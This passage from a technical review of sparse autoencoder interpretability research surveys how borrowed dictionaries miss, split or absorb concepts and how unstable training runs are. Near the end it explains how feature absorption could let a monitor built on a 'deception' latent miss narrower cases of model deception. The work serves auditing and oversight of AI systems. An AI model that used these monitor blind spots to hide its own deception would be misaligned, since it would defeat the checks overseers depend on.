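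| Text | Qwen, first SAE | Qwen, both SAEs | Llama, first SAE | Llama, both SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 57.1% | 71.6% | 55.1% | 70.2% |
| Russian | 45.5% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| UN debates | 69.3% | 77.4% | 66.8% | 75.6% |

On Russian text, adding a small second SAE with five active latents per token halved the variance that the Qwen SAE left unexplained. Much of the missing variance was therefore regular enough for a small dictionary to capture. The Qwen SAE did even worse on Japanese, explaining only 34.8% of the variance, and the second SAE raised this to 69.5%.

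Some of the added latents also had no close equivalent in the original dictionary. For a latent that responds to oxygen in chemical contexts, the nearest existing entries were for numerical thresholds, people's names and phrases about risk. Koriagin and colleagues looked at only five latents this way, so the comparison doesn't show how many concepts were missing. A few latents for Russian text in general could explain a good part of the improvement on Russian.

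The gain did not require training on the errors. When Koriagin and colleagues added 1,024 latents to the original Qwen SAE and trained only those, explained variance on UN debates was 77.4%, the same as with a second SAE, though slightly more latents were active. On chemistry and Russian, it was slightly higher than with a second SAE. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from having new latents and relevant text to train them on.

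### The cost of narrow training

A dictionary adapted to one domain can become a poor fit everywhere else. Koriagin and colleagues also trained the whole Qwen SAE further on UN debates, with this result:

| SAE | Explained variance, UN debates | Explained variance, general text | L0, general text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3% | 71.9% | 50 |
| Original plus second SAE | 77.4% | 71.9% | 50 |
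| Original, fully retrained on debates | 85.0% | 51.5% | 81 |

Full retraining fit the debates best by far, but the retrained SAE explained much less of the general text and used more latents. After full retraining on chemistry, explained variance on general text fell to 44.8%. This loss matters even within one domain, because a medical conversation can involve concepts that have little to do with medicine. For example, a dictionary trained only on exam questions may have no entry for a patient's distress.

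A second SAE avoids this problem only if it is trained on enough text. With fewer than 100 million tokens, it reduced explained variance on general text by up to 31%, but after about 200 million the reduction was under 1%. The textbook collections in *Domain specific SAEs* had 1 to 10 million tokens, so training a second SAE on them could be risky.

Training repeatedly on a small collection of text doesn't necessarily make up for its size. Muhamed and colleagues found that several passes over their physics sample improved results on similar papers but worsened them on physics text in another format. But *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, by Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, reports experiments on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 which suggest that once a collection provides enough different activations, reusing them works about as well as collecting new ones.

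### Training on the model's own text

The training text can also come from the model itself. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) suspected that training an SAE on outside text produces latents that reflect the dataset instead of the model. They prompted each model with only the start-of-text token, let it generate freely, and trained SAEs on roughly 100 million tokens of the output.

They first measured how consistent the dictionaries were by training two SAEs on each text with different random starting values, pairing up their latents, and counting the pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia 2.8B, 29% of latents had such a match when the SAEs were trained on the model's own text, compared with 13% to 22% for three collections of instructions. Pythia is a base model, so the instructions were probably unfamiliar to it. For the smaller Pythia 1.4B,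 two of the three collections did as well as the model's own text.

Cho and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on a model's own text with dictionaries trained on web text, using five models and two web corpora. The model's own text gave less consistent latents in nine of the ten comparisons. They conclude that web text is diverse enough to cover what these models represent. This result is evidence against the idea that ordinary training text is a major source of bad latents.

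In other tests, SAEs trained on the model's own text did better. They gave the best results in 12 of 18 text classification comparisons. In five of seven models, they also had a smaller share of "fake features", which are latents that are often active on random sequences of tokens. This measure detects dictionary entries that don't represent anything specific, but not concepts that lack an entry.

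Text that a model writes without a prompt may also leave out much of what the model can represent. The texts from Gemma 2B began with only 0.4% of the tokens in its vocabulary. Refusals would rarely appear in such text, because nobody has asked the model for anything. McDougall and colleagues deal with this in *Gemma Scope 2* by training SAEs on chat models' responses to real users' prompts, for models of up to 27 billion parameters.

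The way an SAE receives the text may matter too. *Breaking the Block*, a 2026 conference paper, introduces a training method that follows how chat models process whole conversations. It reports much smaller reconstruction errors than earlier methods and up to three times as many high-quality latents. An SAE could therefore fit conversations badly even if its training data included many of them.

### Whether the encoder or the directions fail

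A borrowed SAE can fail because its encoder selects the wrong latents or because its dictionary lacks the right directions. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, separated the two using artificial activations, for which they knew the true directions. They generated each activation as

y = Az

where z lists the strengths of the concepts, most of which are zero, and the columns of A are the true directions. There were more concepts than dimensions.

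The test text combined familiar concepts in new ways. In the simplest case, concepts 1 and 2 appear together in training, as do concepts 2 and 3, but 1 and 3 appear together only in the test. A classifier uses the SAE's latents to decide whether concept 1's strength is above 0.5. A latent that mixes concepts 1 and 2 can work well in training, because the two always occur together there, but fail in the test.

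An SAE's encoder computes the weights in a single step, using a rule learned from the training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues replaced it with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best weights separately for each activation. FISTA minimises the same kind of sum as early SAE training, squared error plus a sparsity penalty, but has no learned rule that could depend on familiar combinations. When FISTA used the true directions, the classifier reached about 97% accuracy on new combinations, with anywhere from 50 to 10,000 concepts. But FISTA recovered the concepts hardly any better than the SAE's own encoder when it used an SAE's directions, because these were too far from the true ones for better weights to compensate.

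The SAEs' directions were already wrong before the test on new combinations exposed the problem, and more training data didn't fix them. A slower method, which alternates between finding weights with FISTA and updating the directions, reached 92% accuracy on new combinations when there were no more than 500 concepts. With 10,000 concepts, it also failed to learn good directions.

Linear probes reached only 83% where the slower method reached 92%. A model can represent a concept along a single direction even if no linear classifier can reliably detect it, because other concepts interfere. In an example from Barin-Pacela and colleagues, with a million concepts of which 100 are active at a time, recovering the concepts takes about 920 dimensions with a suitable nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. Many language models have a number of dimensions between these two figures, so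 a failed linear probe is weak evidence that a concept is absent.

The tests on real language models are less informative about new text because their training and test examples came from the same datasets. On eight classification tasks with Gemma 2 2B, average accuracy was 95.8% with the slower method, 94.6% with a TopK SAE and 95.6% with a probe on the original activations. No public benchmark of natural text holds back known combinations of concepts from training, so the finding that directions are the main problem when concepts appear in new combinations comes from experiments on artificial data.

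The refusal experiment provides some support from a real model. The researchers compared the refusal direction with the direction of every latent, a comparison that doesn't involve the encoder. The best match in the chat SAE was much closer than the best match in the Pile SAE, so a better encoder alone could not have given the Pile SAE an equally good single latent. But encoders can also fail on new text. Dorrell's SAE, for example, activated a latent for islands and beaches on indented code, and the Geometry-Adaptive Explainer of Lim and colleagues would not correct that error.

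### Whether broader training text is enough

A very wide dictionary trained on varied text might make specialised ones unnecessary. The researchers who ran the refusal experiment suggested this but did not test it. Results on Russian text give the idea some support. The Llama SAE explained almost as much variance on Russian as on general text (65.7% against 67.2%), whereas the Qwen SAE, trained on educational web pages, fell from 71.9% to 45.5%. The two SAEs come from different models, so the training text may not be the reason for the difference. The Llama SAE also explained only 55.1% of the variance on chemistry text, so an SAE that does well on one kind of unfamiliar text may still do poorly on another.

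*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses SAE latents to detect properties of text and compares SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, both trained on chatbot conversations. The latents from the 70B model had similar F1 scores on three datasets with different content, which suggests that a dictionary trained on chats can be useful on other kinds of text. But they outperformed the latents from the 8B model mainly on text similar to the training conversations, so using a larger model did not by itself make the dictionary more general. The test covers only properties that a latent can label, so it can't identify concepts that have no latent.

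Training on more varied text can also involve a trade-off. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that random samples of text generally gave better reconstructions, while samples chosen for diversity often gave latents that were easier to interpret. Even a corpus that covers every domain may contain too few examples of a rare concept for the dictionary to learn a separate latent for it, unless the dictionary is extremely large.

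Researchers can also add extra text from one domain to a general corpus, an approach that *Domain specific SAEs* credits to Anthropic. Anthropic's researchers reported that this gave the SAE more latents related to that domain. This approach could avoid some of the damage from training on a single domain, but researchers still have to choose the domain in advance.

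## Experiments that change the size of the dictionary

The number of latents in an SAE limits how many concepts it can represent separately, however varied its training text is. Researchers study this limit by training SAEs of different sizes on the same activations. Larger SAEs have latents for concepts that smaller ones lack. But the latents for concepts the smaller SAEs already covered also change as size increases, and a general concept with its own latent in a small SAE may not have one in a large SAE.

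### One latent becomes several

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents on one layer of their small language model. The smallest had a single latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. The SAE with 4,096 latents had three, which together were active on about the same tokens as that single latent. One responded mainly to letters in base64 strings and another mainly to digits. The third responded to strings that encode readable text, a pattern the researchers recognized only after noticing its strong response to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces.

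They coined the term feature splitting for cases like this, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one as the dictionary grows. An explanation from the smallest SAE would describe an encoded email and an encoded image both as base64, but the larger dictionary shows that the model distinguishes between them.

The narrower latents can also differ in how they affect the model's predictions. The 512-latent SAE has a latent for the word "the" in mathematical writing, which makes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely to come next. The 16,384-latent SAE has a latent for "the" in machine learning, which makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and one for "the" in abstract algebra, which makes "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely.

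Bricken and colleagues suggested that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries would provide a "summary" of the model, covering roughly the same subjects in less detail. If that were right, the choice of size would matter fairly little.

### Rare concepts need large dictionaries

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. They trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the model's middle layer. Many latents in the larger SAEs were dead, meaning never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The share was 2% in the smallest SAE and 65% in the largest, leaving the largest with about 12 million working latents.

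The researchers then looked for latents that matched particular concepts. They gave the model a short phrase, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that were most active on the last token. Claude wrote a description of each latent, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found latents in the largest SAE for only about 60% of the boroughs. An explanation of the model's activations using only those latents would have no term for the other boroughs.

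This doesn't prove that the model has a separate direction for each missing borough. The model might identify a borough through a combination of broader features, as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The SAE might also have a suitable latent that was not among the five most active.

A concept's frequency largely determined whether it had a latent. The researchers took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables) and counted how often each name appeared in text like the SAEs' training data. For all three SAEs, the frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having its own latent was slightly below

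1 / (number of working latents)

That is about one in a million tokens for the smallest SAE and one in 12 million for the largest. By the same rule, including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion working latents. Public SAEs are often far smaller. One with 16,384 latents would have an even chance of including a concept that appears about once in 16,000 tokens. The rule comes from one layer of one model, so it is only a rough guide elsewhere.

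The SAEs were trained on text very similar to Claude's training text, so the result can't show whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' text or in Claude's matters. The refusal experiment on Qwen suggests that frequency in the SAE's text matters. A borrowed dictionary trained on web text could therefore lack a latent for a disease that is rare in that text, even if the disease appears throughout a hospital's notes.

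### Stitching two dictionaries together

The Claude dictionaries also showed that a larger SAE can split existing latents and add latents for concepts that a smaller one seems to miss. A latent for San Francisco in the smallest SAE split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The two larger SAEs also had latents for earthquakes, but none of the nearest latents in the smallest SAE seemed related to earthquakes.

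Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, developed a method called SAE stitching to separate these effects. They take one latent from a larger SAE and add its contribution, its weight times its direction, to a smaller SAE's reconstruction. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE missed, and they call it a novel latent. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already covers that information and the sum counts it twice, so they call it a reconstruction latent.

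Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues compare the latents' directions instead. For SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, they class a latent as novel if its cosine similarity with every latent in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. Latents below this threshold tended to reduce the error when added, while more similar ones tended to increase it.

A reconstruction latent has to replace latents in the smaller SAE. The researchers linked latents from the two SAEs whenever their similarity was above the threshold, then exchanged each linked group as a whole. For example, three narrower latents might replace a single one. These exchanges almost always lowered L0, so the larger SAE represented similar information with fewer active latents. By adding the novel latents and exchanging the linked groups, the researchers could turn a small SAE into a larger one step by step.

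Leask and colleagues compared a sparse autoencoder (SAE) of 768 latents with one of 1,536. In the larger SAE, 657 latents, or 43%, were novel, meaning that they captured information the smaller SAE missed. Adding all of them to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%. The larger SAE's error was 18% lower than the smaller one's, so the novel latents alone provided about half of the improvement. When they compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of latents were reconstruction latents, which capture information the other SAE already has. This suggests that most of the 657 novel latents appeared because the dictionary was larger.

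One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest directions in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. The latent's absence from the smaller SAE was measurable in that SAE's average error, which rose from 2.70 to 3.29 when the latent was active, about twice the increase for the larger SAE.

The exact proportion depends on the threshold, which the researchers chose by inspecting the data (0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs). *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) summarises the stitching results as showing that about a third of latents are novel when a dictionary doubles in size. Either figure suggests that a small dictionary misses some concepts entirely, rather than covering everything in less detail.

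### Breaking latents into parts

Making a dictionary larger may not fill its gaps, because sparsity also encourages large dictionaries to combine concepts. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes separately. A dictionary of six latents can describe any coloured shape with two active at a time. A dictionary of nine latents, one for each combination, needs only one active at a time. The larger dictionary is sparser, but it has no separate latent for "blue" or "square".

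Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 directions of a large SAE for GPT-2, treating each direction as if it were an activation. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. To label a meta-latent, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions and example texts of the latents whose directions were rebuilt from it, and had the model describe what they had in common.

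The latent for Albert Einstein combined meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. The latent for the Android operating system combined meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test the decompositions, the researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the labels of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to choose the latent's description from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

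The meta-latents also resembled the latents of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. Many latents in the large dictionary therefore seem to be combinations of latents from a smaller one.

Leask and colleagues conclude from this evidence that no size is canonical. A canonical dictionary would be unique, complete, and made of parts that cannot be divided further. The small SAEs were incomplete, and many latents in the large ones could be divided. The researchers recommend trying several sizes and choosing the best one for the task.

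The evidence that latents can be divided is weaker than the evidence that dictionaries have gaps. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so these combinations may leave much of each large-dictionary latent unexplained. The study also covers only two fairly small language models and no SAEs as large as those for Claude. It does establish that a borrowed dictionary's size affects which concepts are missing and which are merged.

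### Why a general latent can stop activating

The Einstein latent includes a component for words starting with E. This would cause little trouble if a separate latent for words starting with E also activated on "Einstein". Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that general latents of this kind often do not activate in such cases.

Chanin and colleagues' main example comes from a Gemma Scope SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B. One latent seems to respond to tokens that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. It is inactive on "short", although the model can give the word's first letter and a linear probe can find that letter in the activation. A latent for the word "short" is active instead, and its direction includes part of the "starts with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption because the specific latent takes over part of the general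 one.

Absorption saves active latents, as this comparison shows:

| Token | Active latents without absorption | Active latents with absorption |
|---|---|---|
| "short" | 2 ("starts with S" and "short") | 1 ("short", including "starts with S") |
| Another word starting with S | 1 ("starts with S") | 1 ("starts with S") |
| A word starting with another letter | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction can be exact in both columns. Suppose 5 tokens in every 100 are "short" and another 20 start with S. These 25 tokens need 30 active latents in total without absorption (5 × 2 + 20 × 1) and 25 with it. A penalty on activity therefore favours absorption, as in Dorrell's labrador example. Under a fixed limit such as TopK, the SAE can use the freed latent for something else.

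Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial activations made from four known features at the same frequencies, one general and three specific. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents recovered all of them. When one specific feature occurred only together with the general one, the general latent stopped activating in exactly those cases, and the specific latent's direction became the sum of the two features' directions.

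The problem also occurred with an imperfect hierarchy, in a test where the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time. When both features were present, the general latent was still active, but at a strength of 0.67 instead of 1. A monitor that reports only strong activations could miss these cases too.

### Absorption in language models

To measure absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues prompted Gemma 2 2B to give the first letter of individual words, a task where the correct answer is always known. They trained a probe for each letter and found the SAE latent whose encoder weights best matched it. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs they tested detected first letters as well as the probes did. In SAEs with a low L0, the letter latents tended to be right when active but missed many words that began with their letter. In those with a high L0, the latents tended to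 catch more of these words but were also active on more words that began with other letters.

An inactive letter latent isn't enough to prove absorption, because the model might get the word's first letter from somewhere else. To test this, the researchers set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter fell. On "short", zeroing the latent for that word had by far the largest effect. The effect vanished when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, so the model was relying on that absorbed component and not on the rest of the latent.

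To calculate the absorption rate, they count the tokens on which every latent for the letter is inactive and a single other latent, partly aligned with the probe, clearly has the largest effect. They divide this count by the number of tokens the probe classifies correctly. The rate rose as the dictionary widened from 16,000 to 65,000 latents and as L0 fell. Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

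Bussmann and colleagues used a version of this test on layer 12 of the same Gemma model and found an absorption rate of 0.49 for an SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 40. The original measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases in which several latents share the absorbed concept or the general latent is weakly active.

However, first letters may be an extreme case. Every word has one, and common words often have their own latents, so absorption can happen in many places. The absorption rate for a concept such as medical advice or dishonesty could be quite different, and it is harder to measure because nobody has an undisputed list of correct answers.

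Absorption occurs with meanings as well as spelling. Bussmann and colleagues fitted SAEs to a small model trained on children's stories. In the SAE with 300 latents, one responded to female words in general, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. In the SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was inactive on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. Someone reading the larger SAE's explanation of "Lily" would find no sign that the model treats it as a female name.

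### Training methods that protect general latents

Bussmann and colleagues propose a different kind of SAE, which they call a Matryoshka SAE after the Russian nesting dolls. It has one list of latents, and training requires the beginning of the list to reconstruct the activation without help from the rest. For Gemma 2 2B, they used the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and then all 65,536. The training loss adds up the five errors:

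loss = ‖x − x̂₁‖² + ‖x − x̂₂‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₅‖²

where x̂₁ uses only the first 2,048 latents, x̂₂ the first 6,144, and so on. Suppose that the latent for female words is among the first 2,048 and the one for "Lily" comes later. If the general latent were silent on "Lily", the first reconstruction would lose that information and its error would rise. Training therefore keeps the general latent active even though a more specific one is available.

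The researchers compared this with a standard SAE of the same size, which used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that limits the average number of active latents across many tokens. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| Measure | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed to detect a first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

Matryoshka SAEs had slightly worse reconstruction and took about 50% longer to train, but they isolated concepts better, so removing the latents for one category had less effect on other categories. On most of the tests, their scores stayed level or improved as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while the scores of other designs often fell.

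The standard SAE explains more variance, but its letter latents miss far more of the words they should cover.

The method protects a general latent only if the latents that could absorb it come in a later group. The last group alone has 34,816 latents, and the loss does not prevent them from absorbing one another. If a general concept is too rare to be learned in an early group, its latent could still develop gaps.

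*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to ordinary SAE training. Sparsity penalties treat each activation separately, so they don't encourage the SAE to use the same latent for a concept every time it appears. The new penalty treats a latent's weights across a whole batch of activations as one vector and computes its length (the square root of the sum of squares).

A small example shows why this discourages absorption. Take five activations that all contain a general concept at strength 1, one of which also contains a specific concept at strength 1 in a perpendicular direction. Without absorption, the general latent's weights are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, and the specific latent's are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. With absorption, they are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0 for the general latent, and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1.41 for the specific one. The two penalties are:

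| | Sum of all weights | Sum of the two lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | 6.00 | 3.24 |
| With absorption | 5.41 | 3.41 |

Absorption lowers the usual penalty on the sum of the weights but raises the new one. Jin and colleagues apply the new penalty to each latent and its nearest neighbour, and multiply it by the square of the two latents' cosine similarity. The penalty therefore hardly affects latents for unrelated concepts, whose directions are nearly perpendicular.

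They report that the penalty reduces both splitting and absorption while preserving reconstruction quality, which would avoid the main drawback of Matryoshka SAEs. Their proof that the penalty opposes absorption assumes that the general concept is common and strong enough compared with the specific one. This condition held for 88% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked in their SAEs, and absorption was slight in the rest.

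Both methods have to be used while an SAE is being trained, so they can improve the dictionaries that people borrow in future but can't restore a general latent to an already published SAE.

### Splitting as a choice of detail

Splitting is not always a fault. Chanin and colleagues describe a Gemma Scope SAE that has separate latents for words starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L". Both are easy to identify, and together they detect the letter much better than either does alone. Whether one latent or two is more useful depends on the question. Bricken and colleagues suggest using a coarse dictionary to find a broad category of behaviour and a finer one to investigate it, as they did with base64.

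This defence works when the narrower latents cover every case and the reader can find them all. The two L latents meet both conditions fairly well. A concept spread across hundreds of narrow latents may not, because someone has to recognise what those latents have in common before adding them together. Absorption is more serious because the general latent still exists and looks reliable.

This could easily mislead someone who is auditing a model for unwanted behaviour. Suppose a latent is labelled "deception", but narrower latents have absorbed deception about money and about test results. A monitor that uses only the general latent would miss both kinds, and any count based on that latent would understate how often the model represents deception.

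The label would not show that the latent misses some texts it should respond to, because the label is based on the texts where the latent is active. Researchers studying Claude 3 Sonnet could check how well active latents matched their labels, but found it much harder to measure how reliably a latent responds to everything its label covers.

An auditor who tries to remove or change the concept could also get uneven results. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that Gemma reported by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. This worked better with SAEs of 16,000 latents than with SAEs of 65,000. Even with the best SAEs, the edit worked completely for some words but not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, although other faults in the latents could contribute.

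An auditor who has to borrow a dictionary can therefore use a narrower SAE for the same layer to check a wide one. The narrow SAE lacks latents for many rare concepts, but it may still have a working latent for the general concept. If that latent is active on a text and its counterpart in the wide SAE is not, the auditor can look among the wide SAE's other active latents for the one that has absorbed the concept.

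## Experiments that repeat the training or change the method

Two SAEs of the same size, trained on the same activations, can differ because training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the random seed. A published SAE usually comes from a single seed, and another seed would have given a different dictionary.

### The same training with another seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on a feed-forward layer of Pythia 160M. Both SAEs received the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only the random seed differed.

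The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so the researchers first had to pair them up. They used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They ran it once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions. A latent counted as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. 42% of the latents met this standard. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

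In further tests on Pythia, the overlap between SAEs trained with different seeds rose with longer training but fell as the dictionary grew. This is a problem for finding rare concepts, which requires large dictionaries. Training more SAEs matched more of the latents, but only slowly. With nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents still had no match in any of the other eight.

Some of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.87 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. On average, though, latents found in more of the SAEs had better labels.

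Earlier studies had found that more than 90% of latents were shared between seeds on GPT-2. Those studies used smaller SAEs with ReLU and the early sparsity penalty, and Paulo and Belrose confirmed that such SAEs agree more than TopK SAEs with a similar L0. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how much stability each design gains and what it costs. For each latent, they calculated the share of other training runs with a decoder direction at a similarity of 0.7 or more. They called a latent stable if the share was at least 95% and unstable if it was at most 5%. These are results for SAEs with 16,384 latents on layer 7 of GPT-2:

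| SAE | L0 | Explained variance | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The ReLU SAE is by far the most stable but has the worst reconstruction. The TopK figures look better than those for Pythia partly because this test leaves out the encoder and the dictionaries are smaller. Longer training did not eliminate the instability for TopK, as the unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

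Comparisons between public SAEs can hide this variation. Google DeepMind researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so two of them may agree partly for that reason.

### Good reconstruction comes before reproducible latents

A developer who watches only the reconstruction error might stop training before the latents have settled. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. With 25 million tokens or more, the reconstructions generally preserved the model's predictions about as well as the reference did. The researchers then matched the latents by the same method as Paulo and Belrose:

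| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

"Same partner" means that the encoder and decoder pairings agree, however weak the similarity. Most latents had such a partner even at the smallest budget, but a latent and its partner could have quite different meanings. In one pair with a similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the 5-million-token SAE responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

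The study compares small runs with a large one, so it does not show how well two 500-million-token runs would agree. Two of the three matched pairs that the researchers print have the same index number in both SAEs, so the smaller runs may have started from the same weights as the reference. With different seeds, the overlap could be even lower.

### When the data allow only one answer

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, an SAE trained on part of the data will approach the same latents as one trained on all of it. One condition is identifiability, which here means that all the best solutions contain the same latents, possibly in a different order. Without it, two perfectly trained SAEs could differ even with unlimited data.

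Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, give a small example in which two different sets of concepts explain the same activations equally well. An activation takes only two values, u and v, equally often. In the first explanation, concepts c and d are equally common, c always produces u, and d always produces v. In the second, concept a is present three quarters of the time and produces u in two thirds of those cases and v in the rest, while concept b is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces v. Both explanations predict u half of the time (in the second, 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2). However, v always means d in the first explanation and is equally likely to mean a or b in the second. More activations can't show which explanation is right, so choosing between them requires an extra assumption.

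The weights can be ambiguous even when the directions are fixed. For example, a dictionary with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2 can describe the activation (2, 1) exactly in more than one way. One description uses the first two directions, with weights of 2 and 1. Another uses the first and third, with weights of 1 and √2. Both have two active latents, but a reader would see different labels.

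Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that some dictionaries always allow this kind of alternative, so a reproducible dictionary does not guarantee reproducible explanations. To rule it out, they require that

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for any weights z on the latents that are active on either of two activations. A small δ means that these latents have nearly perpendicular directions. In the example, subtracting one description from the other gives the weights (1, 1, −√2), whose squared length is 4. The corresponding sum of directions is zero, so the condition fails for every δ below 1.

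If the condition holds and the reconstruction is good, and if the concepts occur in varied enough combinations, then separate training runs must give nearly the same directions and weights. Nelson and colleagues make three changes to a TopK SAE to get closer to this. They allow negative weights, so that one latent can cover a direction and its opposite. They add a training penalty that pushes the SAE towards meeting the condition, and they replace the one-step encoder with one that refines the latents' weights over five steps.

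They tested these changes by training several SAEs of each type and comparing which latents were active on the same input. The table gives the number of latents active in both runs as a share of those active in either. The artificial data have 4,096 known random directions, and DINOv2 is an image model from Meta.

| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia 160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 11.3% | 39.8% | 51.9% |
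| With negative weights | 48.7% | 63.1% | 52.4% |
| With the penalty as well | 48.7% | 52.6% | 58.5% |
| With all three changes | 99.7% | 37.5% | 35.6% |

The full method is almost perfectly reproducible on artificial data, but on both real models it is the least reproducible method, even though it reconstructs their activations best. Nelson and colleagues think the remaining obstacle is finding the best solution during training. They clarify what a reproducible dictionary needs, and allowing negative weights already helps on Pythia, but they have no method that makes an SAE for a real model fully reproducible.

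Their definition also covers only agreement between runs. Two SAEs could agree perfectly and still both lack a concept that the model represents.

### Concepts that an architecture cannot isolate

The encoder's design may be one cause of such a shared gap. In *Projecting Assumptions* (2025), Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues show that each type of SAE assumes a particular arrangement of concepts in the activations and can miss concepts arranged differently.

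A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary. If three concepts lie at positions 0, 1 and 2 along a line, any boundary that puts the middle concept on the active side also puts one of the others there, so no single latent can isolate it. TopK keeps only the k largest latents active, which makes the region where each latent is active more flexible, but mainly helps separate concepts by angle. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every activation, however complicated the concept is.

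Hindupur and colleagues tested both limits with artificial clusters of points, each representing a concept. In the first test, the clusters lay at different distances from the origin in two dimensions, and a straight line could separate only the distant ones. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached a perfect F1 score of 1 for a distant cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for one near the origin, at any level of sparsity. TopK did moderately badly on both.

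In the second test, five clusters occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. A TopK SAE explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. The six-dimensional cluster, for example, needed a k of 8. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs did better because they could activate more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

Real models may contain both one-dimensional and multidimensional concepts. Earlier research found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions, while other concepts seem to need only one. A TopK SAE with a low k could reconstruct the one-dimensional concepts well but miss much of a concept that needs more dimensions.

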